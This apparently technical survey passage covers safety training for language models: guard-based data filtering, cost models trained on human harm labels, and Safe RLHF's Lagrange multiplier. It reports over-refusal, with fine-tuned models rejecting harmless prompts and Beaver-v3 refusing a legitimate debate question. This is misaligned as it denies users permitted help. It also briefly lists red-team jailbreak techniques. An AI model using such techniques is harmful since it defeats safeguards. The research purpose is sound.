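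For the DPO stage, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on harm. After DPO, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 for the 8B model, from 94.4 to 89.0 for the 70B model and from 87.7 to 85.5 for the 405B model. The missing harm rating is a plausible cause, but the scores alone aren't enough to prove it.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which covers a later model family from the same institute, describes filters that the team made mainly for its reasoning model and reused for its instruction model. The institute has published one script for filtering reasoning traces and another for WildChat. The team also filtered by licence, keeping only prompts that allow commercial use from one set of reasoning traces. A dataset described as "filtered" may therefore not have been checked by a guard, so developers who reuse it should find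 out what the filter looked for.

For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt and kept the one that its reward model scored highest. Meta collected data and trained the model in six rounds. For both fine-tuning and DPO, it used safety data that combined adversarial prompts with borderline ones that the model should answer helpfully, such as how to steal the spotlight from a friend. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity, and the 8B models needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70B models to become comparably safe. Human-written data was prone to errors where the safety rules were subtle, so Meta built AI tools to help check it.

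NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports using a safety classifier to filter answers to unsafe prompts. The company took unsafe prompts from Nemotron Content Safety v2 (its later name for Aegis 2.0) and Gretel Safety Alignment v1, added jailbreak prompts from Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K, and balanced them with safe prompts. To get good refusals, it wrapped the unsafe prompts in templates that asked for a suitable reply, such as a referral to a suicide prevention helpline, and then filtered the answers with the classifier. Safety data makes up less than 1% of a blend of over 18 million samples, so probably fewer than 200,000. The description gives no count of rejected answers and no comparison with unfiltered training, so it doesn't show how much the filter helped.

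According to the model page for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the company screened training data with a guard based on Gemma 3 4B that it had trained on Nemotron Content Safety v2. If the same guard filtered the safety answers, it had probably been trained on many of those prompts and their labels, so its accuracy on them may not carry over to unfamiliar prompts.

NVIDIA also found that some of its teacher models occasionally wrote nationalistic answers, so it deleted every sample that matched patterns such as "our nation" or "our values". A keyword filter takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but this one would presumably also delete a harmless draft of a company's mission statement.

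### Comparisons of filtered and unfiltered training

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before the answer, and the trace can be harmful even when the answer is safe. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) used Llama Guard to judge the traces and answers of DeepSeek's R1 models separately. A harmful trace accompanied a safe answer in 22.4% of outputs on StrongREJECT and 8.1% on WildJailbreak. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep all of these outputs, and fine-tuning would then train the policy on the harmful reasoning.

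To build a safety dataset, Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful, and sampled five answers to each from a 70B version of R1. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard passed all five answers, then chose one of those answers at random. This left 40,000 examples, 17,888 from harmful prompts and 22,112 from harmless ones. The round total and the identical counts in the two harmless categories (11,056 each) suggest that the team also trimmed the set, so the filter may not account for every removed prompt.

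They fine-tuned a 7B R1 model on the result and compared it with a copy that had trained on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts:

| Training data | Safe on StrongREJECT | Safe on WildJailbreak | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |

Training on SafeChain made the model moderately safer without hurting its coding, while training on the GPT-3.5 answers made it very safe but much worse at coding. The two datasets differ in the source of their answers, and neither is an unfiltered copy of the other, so the experiment doesn't show how much, if anything, the filter contributed.

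Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, came closer to testing this kind of filter. They had Qwen3-8B answer the prompts itself, applied the same rule that all five answers must pass, and trained the model on what remained. Their safety average combines the share of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts, so lower is better. The model's average rose from 19.6% to 21.3%, so the filtered data didn't help.

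If a model answers a prompt safely with probability α, all five answers are safe, and the prompt stays in the data, with probability α⁵. A prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of staying. At 50% the chance is 3%, and at 20% it is 0.03%. The filter therefore removes nearly every prompt the model could have learned from.

Keeping a prompt if any of its answers passes would retain many more difficult prompts, but it would also let through more harmful answers that the guard misses. If all five answers to a prompt are harmful and the guard misses a quarter of harmful answers at random, at least one passes 76% of the time.

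Lee and colleagues put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They filtered the resulting traces with Llama Guard 3 and trained the model on them without the instruction. Qwen3-8B's safety average (lower is better) fell to 4.5%, while refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. Most of the safety gain must come from the instruction, since filtering without it had failed. Llama Guard 3 also judged harmfulness in the final tests, so the results may look better than they would with an independent judge.

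Training the same model, Qwen3-8B, on SafeChain's data raised its rate of harmful answers to StrongREJECT's prompts from 4.5% to 39.0%. The data had made the R1 models safer, but they were much less safe to begin with. One possible explanation is that even filtered answers from a less safe model can make a safer model give more harmful answers.

There is also a mathematical reason to filter the policy's own answers instead of importing another model's. Suppose the guard passes a share α of the policy's answers to a prompt. Lee and colleagues show that any training target r made up only of passing answers differs from the original policy by

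$$KL(r \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log \alpha + KL(r \,\|\, \pi_0^+)$$

Here π₀ is the original policy and π₀⁺ is the same policy restricted to answers that pass. The first term is unavoidable. The second is zero only if the developer trains on the policy's own passing answers in their original proportions. If the guard passes 97% of the answers to a harmless prompt, the first term is 0.03, and the average of any score from 0 to 1 can shift by at most 0.03. If it passes only 10%, as might happen with a harmful prompt, the first term is 2.3. The formula describes the training target, which the trained model may not match exactly.

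How the answers are written may matter more than the exact cutoff. *STAR-1* (2025) uses a language model's ratings to select 1,000 examples whose reasoning refers to written safety policies. A lower-rated set of 1,000 still beat 1,000 random SafeChain examples by 13.4% on safety.

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safety. *DataShield* (2026) tested this with 10,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two sets of everyday instructions. Training on all the Alpaca data badly damaged the safety of Qwen2.5 but barely affected Llama 3. In one unfiltered run, the attack success rate on HarmBench reached 83.5%. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest estimated risk lowered attack success, though some models were still much less safe than before fine-tuning. The best filters were those from *DataShield* and *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), which both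 examine the model's internal representation of each example. A safety classifier would probably pass most of these examples because their content is harmless.

Filtering pretraining data has produced similar results. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing text related to biological threats gave models lasting protection against harmful fine-tuning on that subject. Filtering for general toxicity didn't consistently make models more resistant to such fine-tuning, and in two earlier studies it sometimes made them easier to attack. Withholding specific knowledge seems easier than preventing a general willingness to comply with harmful requests.

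### When every example is correct

A filter judges examples one at a time, so it can't detect a bad mix. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, repeated an earlier recipe that adds 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals to 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. GPT-4o wrote the refusals. A guard would presumably pass nearly all of them, and they did make the models much safer. But all three models also refused more than 20% of XSTest's harmless prompts:

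| Model | Safe answers to harmful prompts | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 27% | 28% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 34% | 66% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 21% | 41% | 6% |

The refusal columns cover only harmless prompts that look toxic. Refusal pairs made up less than 5% of the data, so a small share is enough to cause the problem.

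Lu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to how training generalises. Teaching a model to refuse one prompt makes it more likely to refuse other prompts, to the extent that they affect the model's parameters in similar ways. They measured this similarity and found it was high between toxic prompts and harmless ones that look toxic. It stayed roughly constant throughout training, so the model never learned to tell the two apart. Early in the training of the 1.5B model, even an ordinary question about hurricanes had about a 10% chance of being refused.

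The obvious way to reduce these refusals is to add harmless prompts that sound toxic, with helpful answers, to the training data. Adding XSTest's prompts this way cut OR-Bench refusals from 66% to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B, but refusals stayed at 41% for Llama 3 8B and rose from 28% to 31% for the smallest model. A separate training stage that pushes apart the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts worked better, cutting OR-Bench refusals to between 15% and 29%. After this stage, the two larger models' answers lost to those from the original recipe slightly more often than they beat them.

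Lambert and colleagues found that contrasting prompts like those in CoCoNot helped prevent over-refusal, and Meta reports the same for its borderline prompts. Their datasets are much larger and more varied than 250 XSTest prompts, which may explain their greater success.

### Filtering compared with a penalty in the reward

A filter keeps most harmful answers out of the training data, but it gives the policy no signal against the harmful answers it would write itself. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the data and lowers that of others only indirectly. If the policy tends to explain how to break into an account, it may continue to do so even if the filter removes every example of this from the data. A reward penalty applies to such answers directly, since the policy writes them during training. DPO also trains against harmful answers, but only those the developer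 collected beforehand.

Despite this, filtering can compete with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B both ways, using a guard's score as the safety reward for GRPO:

| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered refusals | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| Filtered refusals with a KL term on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
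| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |

Filtering produced a safer model than reinforcement learning and took about a seventh of the time. But this result comes from one very small model, and the instruction to refuse improved its filtered data. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), by contrast, a model trained with reinforcement learning was safer than one trained on STAR-1's curated examples in nearly every category of the AttaQ benchmark. These results don't show which method is better in general. Because filtering is faster, it makes sense to filter first and use reinforcement learning for the harmful behaviour that remains.

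Repeating the filter is a poor substitute for that second stage if the guard always misses the same kind of answer. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers to some group of prompts are harmful, and the guard catches three quarters of them and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones. If the policy learns to match the filtered data exactly, 15% of its answers will be harmful after one round. If the guard's misses were random, a second round would reduce this to 4%. But if the misses are all of one kind that the guard never flags, the share stays at 15% however often the developer repeats the process. To reduce it further, the developer needs a different guard or people to read a sample of the answers that pass.

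## Training a cost model from human labels

A developer whose rules don't match those of any open safety classifier can train its own cost model on human labels. The best-documented example comes from a group at Peking University. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) released a large set of labelled answers, and *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al.) used the same labelling scheme to train its cost models.

### How annotators label an answer

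The questions in BeaverTails come from two public collections of provocative prompts, one of them Anthropic's. Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, wrote several answers to each. About 70 annotators then labeled the answers in two stages.

In the first stage, an annotator reads a question and its answer together and checks them against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, violence, theft, privacy violations, drugs and weapons, and self-harm. The annotator labels the answer "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. An answer can be safe even if the question is harmful. For example, if someone asks how to steal from a grocery store, the annotator would label "safe" an answer saying that stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences.

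In the second stage, the annotator sees several answers to the same question and ranks them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The group required that safe answers always rank above harmful ones for harmlessness. Each ranking yields a comparison for every pair of answers, so three answers give three comparisons and six give fifteen.

Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, but 61.65% when asked for a single overall preference between the same answers. In the researchers' own spot checks, approval fell from at least 90% for the separate judgments to below 80% for the overall preference.

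None of these agreement rates is high, since guessing between two answers would give 50%. In the larger BeaverTails release, agreement on the separate rankings was 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, no better than for the combined preference in Safe RLHF. Separating the two questions may therefore help less than the first comparison suggests. Annotators agreed more often, 81.68% of the time, on whether an answer was safe, which is a good reason to train on these safety labels as well as the rankings.

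### The loss

Suppose annotators judged answer A more harmful than answer B. As with a reward model, training on this comparison alone would raise A's cost, C(A), relative to C(B). But comparisons determine only the differences between costs, which would stay the same if 10 were added to every cost. We therefore couldn't tell from a cost of 3 whether an answer is harmful. A safety constraint needs a fixed threshold that separates harmless answers from harmful ones.

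Dai and colleagues get this fixed point by imagining an answer y₀ that lies exactly on the border and has a cost of zero. A harmful answer should lose a harmlessness comparison with y₀, and a harmless answer should win one. The probability that answer y is more harmful than y₀ is then

$$P(y \text{ more harmful than } y_0) = \sigma(C(y) - 0) = \sigma(C(y)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

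Each safety label therefore acts as one more comparison, and nobody has to write the border answer. With s = +1 for a harmful answer and s = −1 for a harmless one, the loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(C(A) - C(B)) - \log \sigma(s_A C(A)) - \log \sigma(s_B C(B))$$

Suppose A is harmful and has a cost of 1.2, while B is harmless and has a cost of −0.5:

| Term | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
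| A is more harmful than B | −log σ(1.2 + 0.5) | 0.168 |
| A is harmful | −log σ(1.2) | 0.263 |
| B is harmless | −log σ(0.5) | 0.474 |
| Total | | 0.905 |

All three judgements are correct, but the model's confidence is lowest for B, so training mostly lowers B's cost. If both costs were 10 higher, the comparison term would still be 0.168, but B's label term would rise to 9.5.

Dai and colleagues built the model by replacing the last layer of LLaMA-7B with one that outputs a single number, the cost. From the second round of training on, they added a small penalty on the squared costs, which keeps the costs from growing without limit.

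### How accurate the cost models were

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this process. In each round, they collected labels on the current policy's answers, trained a new cost model, and trained the policy against it. From the second round on, they added prompts from researchers who had tried to break the latest policy. They also trained a unified model on data from all three rounds, which they used only for evaluation.

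| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two answers by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Classifying an answer as safe or harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The cost model became less accurate, misclassifying about one answer in seven by round three. This is probably because the answers became harder to classify. Once a policy has stopped giving obviously harmful answers, more of the remaining ones are borderline.

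Disagreement between annotators limits how high ranking accuracy can be. If each annotator picks the consensus answer with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 66.53% implies a p of about 0.79, so a model that always picked the consensus answer would match a single annotator's rankings about 79% of the time. The three cost models come within five percentage points of that.

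By the same calculation, 81.68% agreement on safety labels implies an accuracy ceiling of about 90%, so the first-round classification accuracy of 95.62% looks suspiciously high. Quality checks may have made the labels cleaner than the agreement rate suggests. The training and test sets may also overlap, because each answer belongs to several pairs and splitting the data by pair would put some answers in both sets.

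### Cost model or classifier?

A classifier's score measures its confidence that a text breaks the rules, not how severe the violation is. It might give a crude insult a score of 99% and a vague hint on making a weapon only 70%, so a penalty based on these scores would punish the insult more. Human comparisons can train a cost model to assign the higher cost to whichever one people consider worse. The number of harm categories isn't a reliable measure of severity either, because Ji and colleagues found that answers with several harm labels weren't necessarily more harmful than answers with one.

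To test whether this matters, Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the logits of a safety classifier, which are its raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Harmlessness improved much less. Ji and colleagues report a similar experiment with 14 classifiers, one for each harm category. GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B:

| Safety signal in training | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
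|---|---|---|
| Cost model | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of the 14 probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average of the 14 probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |

Part of this gap may come from how the team used the classifiers. Averaging the scores across categories is a poor choice, since an answer that is 98% likely to be harmful in one category and harmless in the other 13 scores only 0.07. Scale could matter too, because a probability is never negative, so a constraint that requires an average cost below zero would be impossible to meet.

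A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 labelled examples to classify answers as safe or harmful. They replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with this classifier and kept the training method the same. On their own test prompts, the share of safe answers rose from 64.0% to 75.3%. On JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 adversarial prompts, it rose from 57.0% to 71.0%, and the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 47.0% to 64.5%. Human evaluators judged the answers, and WildGuard's ratings showed a similar improvement in safety.

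The swap changed the base model and the training data as well as the loss. The new data contained many jailbreaks, including 200 prompts written in the style of JailbreakBench, so the classifier had an advantage on JailbreakBench itself. A fair comparison would train both kinds of judge from the same base model on the same answers.

The 2023 result is no longer a good reason to reject a classifier, because the classifiers in that experiment were much weaker than current guards, which train on far more varied data. For most developers, a current guard is probably the better default because it requires no new human labels. A cost model makes more sense for a developer that has its own rules, can afford thousands of comparisons and wants the penalty to reflect severity.

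### Released data and later versions

The group has released several datasets:

| Dataset | Labelled material | Harm categories | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-30k (2023) | 30,207 answers | 14 | None |
| BeaverTails-330k (2023) | 99,734 answers, with about three labels each | 14 | None |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024 version) | 265,000 answers | 19 | 3 |
| BeaverTails-V (2025) | Pairs of answers to 32,000 prompts with images | 20 | 3 |

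It has also released reward and cost models. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), by outside researchers, treated these models as the ground truth. It relabelled 10,000 BeaverTails examples with the models' scores, trained policies on the new labels and evaluated those policies with the same models. This works for comparing training methods, but it can't reveal a harmful answer that the cost model misses.

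*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 version, which combines human and AI labelling and divides harmful answers into three levels. Minor harm is brief, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups for a long time and takes national or international resources to repair.

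The severity levels are hard to predict. A classifier trained on them had an F1 of 0.81 for moderate harm, 0.67 for severe harm and 0.49 for minor harm. Its F1 was 0.93 for the simpler task of predicting whether an answer was safe. The paper's formula for the cost model includes only the label terms, but its text also describes the comparison term, so the omission looks like a misprint.

In another test using the 2024 data, training on separate rankings gave a Llama 2 version of Alpaca a harmlessness win rate of 94.0% against the original model, compared with 88.6% for training on a single overall preference. For the Llama 1 version, the difference was only 0.4 points. Training on separate rankings used Safe RLHF, while training on the single preference used ordinary reinforcement learning, so the labels may not account for all of the gain.

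Severity levels proved more useful with images. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators gave inconsistent safe-or-unsafe labels because they focused on different parts of a picture. A guard trained on graded labels was 85% accurate and wrongly flagged 20% of safe answers, while one trained on binary labels was 78% accurate and wrongly flagged 47%. The paper also scored safety from −3 to 3, giving plain refusals 0 or 1 and answers with warnings and useful guidance 2 or 3. A cost model trained on such scores could favour a thoughtful refusal over a curt one, a difference that binary labels don't record.

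The BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF papers list the licence as CC BY-NC 4.0, which prohibits commercial use. But Pandit and colleagues describe the Safe RLHF data as Apache 2.0, which allows it. A company should check the licence of the exact version it downloads, and may need to collect its own labels using the same scheme.

Researchers still use the PKU-SafeRLHF preference data. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained models from eight families on it. DPO and a safety-focused variant made the models much safer but increased over-refusal and lowered answer quality. Cherednichenko and Klypa's own training method avoided most of these side effects with the same data, so the labels alone don't explain the over-refusal.

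### Weaknesses in the labels

The group acknowledges that its annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, that some categories overlap, and that others, such as child abuse and animal abuse, have few examples. One of the original 14 categories, "controversial topics, politics", covers discussion of divisive subjects and political ideologies. Applied literally, it would make an ordinary explanation of socialism count as harmful. The 2024 list drops this category but adds "endangering national security" and "disrupting public order", which a developer should also define carefully before using the labels.

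The answers in BeaverTails-30k are also a problem because they are short (61 words on average) and came from a weak model with sampling settings that sometimes produced garbled text. The 2024 version has 32% less garbled or unclear text. A cost model trained on such data may do badly on a long answer from a current model, especially if the answer has one dangerous paragraph among many harmless ones. BeaverTails consists of provocative prompts, so a cost model trained on it probably also learns little about innocent questions that contain alarming words.

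### Meaning or keywords?

Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model lacks "semantic grounding", meaning that it reacts to alarming words instead of what an answer means. For example, it gave a score of 0.586, which they count as harmful, to an answer about killing time at an airport by reading or listening to music. It gave 0.985 to a refusal to suggest a good place for a murder. Their own classifier gave these answers 0.018 and 0.076.

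In another test, on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF data, the cost model flagged all 534 harmful answers but also 422 of the 466 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 57.8%, far below the 84.54% to 95.62% that Dai and colleagues reported. A version of the new classifier trained on Safe RLHF data got 97.0% right.

A gap this large suggests a problem with the test setup, such as the wrong input format or a shifted threshold. Ji and colleagues found in 2024 that their cost model's scores tracked human safety grades, and that a score of zero was close to the annotators' own boundary between safe and unsafe. That evidence comes from the model's developers and concerns a later version, so it isn't conclusive.

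Even if the results are right, they don't show that keywords are the cause, because a model that flags almost everything will also flag answers with alarming words. A better test would be to reword harmless answers to remove those words and see whether the scores fall. Developers can run this test on any judge they plan to use.

Pandit and colleagues also object on mathematical grounds. When two answers are both harmless but one is slightly more harmful than the other, the comparison term pushes the more harmful one's cost up, while its label pushes the cost down. Five answers have five labels but ten comparisons, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. They calculate that if the safer answer's cost is fixed at −0.9, the other's would settle at about 0.1, on the harmful side of zero.

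This calculation counts each label once, but Dai and colleagues' loss includes both answers' labels in every comparison. With one label term per comparison, the cost settles at −0.45, halfway between −0.9 and zero, so the answer stays on the harmless side of zero. The objection still applies to a developer who trains on many comparisons but uses each label only once.

The replacement classifier learned from binary labels, so it has no direct information about severity. Its labelling rule also counts any content with a possible malicious use as harmful, whatever the user's intent. For example, annotators following this rule marked an answer as unsafe that suggested ways for citizens in a dystopian story to get messages past surveillance, including secret codes and the Tor browser. A developer that wants its model to help novelists would need different labels.

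## Balancing reward and cost with a Lagrange multiplier

A developer with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. The simplest option is to put a fixed weight on the cost. Safe RLHF adjusts the weight during training instead.

### From a limit to a weight

Ideally, the policy would earn as much reward as possible and never give an answer with a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

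$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and the averages are over the training prompts and the policy's answers to them. The number d sets the limit on the average cost, so if d is 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

The next step is to turn the constraint into a penalty with a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

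$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[ -\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda J_C \big]$$

If the policy exceeds the limit, J_C is positive, and increasing λ can make the bracket as large as we like. If the policy is within the limit, J_C is zero or negative, so λ = 0 maximises the bracket and leaves only the reward term. The policy that minimises this worst case therefore earns the most reward possible within the limit, which solves the original problem.

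In practice, training alternates between a small step that improves the policy for the current λ and a small step that adjusts λ. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains that the best policy for a fixed λ has an exact formula in theory, but real training can only approximate it.

### The policy update

PPO judges an answer by its advantage, which is how much better it did than an auxiliary network expected. Safe RLHF computes one advantage for reward, A_R, and another for cost, A_C, and combines them:

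$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}$$

OmniSafe, a code library for safe reinforcement learning, uses the same formula. Dai and colleagues apply the weights to the two PPO losses instead of the advantages, which gives the same result except where PPO clips a large step.

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one. Without the division, a λ of 9 would make the updates much larger as well as more focused on safety, and large updates can destabilise training.

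The division would also weaken the KL penalty if all of that penalty were part of the reward. Dai and colleagues therefore charge half of it to the reward and half to the cost. Writing k for the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's, the combined signal is

$$\frac{\left(R - \frac{\beta}{2}k\right) - \lambda\left(C + \frac{\beta}{2}k\right)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}k$$

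The KL penalty has the same strength whatever λ is. With a β of 0.1, its effective weight is always 0.05. If the whole penalty were in the reward, a λ of 9 would cut its weight from 0.1 to 0.01.

### The multiplier update

After each batch, the algorithm updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda J_C$$

The learning rate α controls how fast λ changes. A single batch gives a noisy estimate of the average cost, so Dai and colleagues use a moving average of the cost model's outputs.

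The five updates below use the third-round settings, where λ starts at 1, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3. The batch costs and the moving average's rule are invented. The rule gives the newest batch half the weight.

| Update | Average cost of the batch | Moving average | Distance above the limit (J_C) | New λ | Share of weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.60 | 62% |
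| 3 | −4 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 64% |
| 4 | −7 | −4.13 | −1.13 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 5 | −8 | −6.06 | −3.06 | 1.35 | 57% |

In the first update, αλJ_C is 0.04 × 1 × 6 = 0.24, so λ becomes e^0.24 = 1.27. The third batch is within the limit, but λ still rises because the moving average lags. λ falls from the fourth update on.

λ sets how many points of reward are needed to offset one point of cost. For example, an answer might be 1.5 points more helpful than expected but 1 point more harmful. When λ is 1, its combined advantage is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25, so training makes the answer more likely. When λ is 1.79, the advantage is −0.10, so training makes it less likely. By the fifth update, λ is 1.35 and the advantage is positive again, at 0.06.

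As a side effect of the update rule, λ moves slowly when it is small and quickly when it is large. If the average cost is 3 points above the limit, one update raises a λ of 0.1 by about 1% but a λ of 2 by 27%. A policy that becomes harmful again after a long safe period may therefore go uncorrected for a while, and a persistent violation can make λ rise sharply. A cap helps with the second problem, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reuses Dai and colleagues' released reward and cost models, keeps λ below a fixed maximum.

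### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The three rounds of Safe RLHF produced the models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Dai and colleagues changed their settings along the way:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on supervised examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) gives the limit as zero, but that is true only for the first round. The last row is the weight on ordinary fine-tuning with Alpaca data, which the team mixed into the reinforcement learning. In each round, the KL penalty compared the policy with the previous round's model, so the policy could move further from the Alpaca model each time.

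In some of the researchers' successful attacks between rounds, the model refused but still gave harmful details. Others asked it to play a role, to list only the advantages of something bad, or to follow a harmful instruction hidden among others. One prompt asked for a Python program that used race to decide whether someone was a good government official, and Beaver-v1 wrote it.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful on the team's evaluation set, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The team also compared the models' answers in pairs and converted the results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

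| Judge | Helpfulness gain | Harmlessness gain |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 363.86 | 237.98 |
| GPT-4 | 244.91 | 268.31 |

On the usual Elo scale, the human scores mean that Beaver-v3 should beat Alpaca-7B in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The scores from GPT-4's evaluation also improved on both measures, but the gain in helpfulness was much smaller than in the human scores.

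The drop in harmful answers is too large to be noise. But the evaluation set consisted of prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. If the other attack prompts went into training, as seems likely, Beaver-v3 was trained on attacks very similar to those in the evaluation. Its 2.45% rate of harmful answers is therefore probably lower than its rate would be on new kinds of attack.

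The set is also a weak test of over-refusal. The helpfulness comparisons would have penalised a policy that refused everything, but mostly on prompts where a refusal was reasonable. In a less clear-cut example from Dai and colleagues, the models were asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 gave arguments for selective admissions, while Beaver-v3 refused because restricting education "goes against every principle of equitable and quality education". They present the refusal as a fix, but a student preparing for a debate would call it over-refusal.

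### Later tests of the Beaver models

*Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) tested all three released Beaver models on 4,488 harmful prompts, 68 from each of 66 categories, and used two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3, to classify the answers. Overall safety had improved, but Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v3 still did badly in some categories, such as adult content.

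Only Beaver-v2 was safe in every category. But on AlpacaEval's prompts, which are very unlikely to draw a harmful answer, GPT-4 rated it less helpful than the model it was trained from. This is the closest thing to an over-refusal test of these models, and it suggests that making Beaver-v2 safer also made it less helpful. It doesn't show how much of the loss was due to refusals, since the answers may just have been worse. None of the later studies described here seems to have run a Beaver model on XSTest or OR-Bench.

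The third round presumably regained helpfulness by giving up some of this safety. The method should behave this way, because λ falls once the average cost is within the limit. The average can also be within the limit while a category is still unsafe.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, tested a released Safe RLHF model and repeated the training on Llama 3.2 3B, a newer and smaller model. They measured safety with the first-round cost model and, separately, with GPT-4:

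| Model | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Released Safe RLHF model | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on Alpaca data | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| The same after Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |

Safe RLHF made both models much safer by either measure, so the basic result holds outside the original team. The size of the improvement is less certain. GPT-4 judged only about half of the released model's answers safe, while Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers had judged almost all of Beaver-v3's harmless. Most of GPT-4's prompts also came from other datasets, so the gap between the two safety columns isn't only due to the judges disagreeing. The cost model that scored the Llama model also provided its training signal, so the 76.7% is probably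 too high.

The Llama run was also only a partial replication. It used a cost model trained on Alpaca's answers, and the description doesn't mention repeated rounds or new attacks. A second round with new labels might have closed some of the gap.

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also uses Safe RLHF as a baseline, on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. On both models, Safe RLHF raised the share of harmless answers and lowered the helpfulness score.

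The lower helpfulness scores in these two studies aren't good evidence of over-refusal. Both used prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, many of which ask for something harmful, and reward models trained only on helpfulness usually give lower scores to refusals of such requests. *MidPO* (2025) does include a harmless request where Safe RLHF was too cautious and scored −4.25 for helpfulness, against 2.7 for the paper's own method, as well as a harmful request where Safe RLHF complied. But both examples were hand-picked for a paper that proposes a competing method.

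### Fixed or adaptive weights?

Dai and colleagues argue that adjusting the weight during training is what lets the policy improve on both goals. To test this, they trained policies with a fixed weight ν on the reward

$$R(x,y) - \nu\, C(x,y)$$

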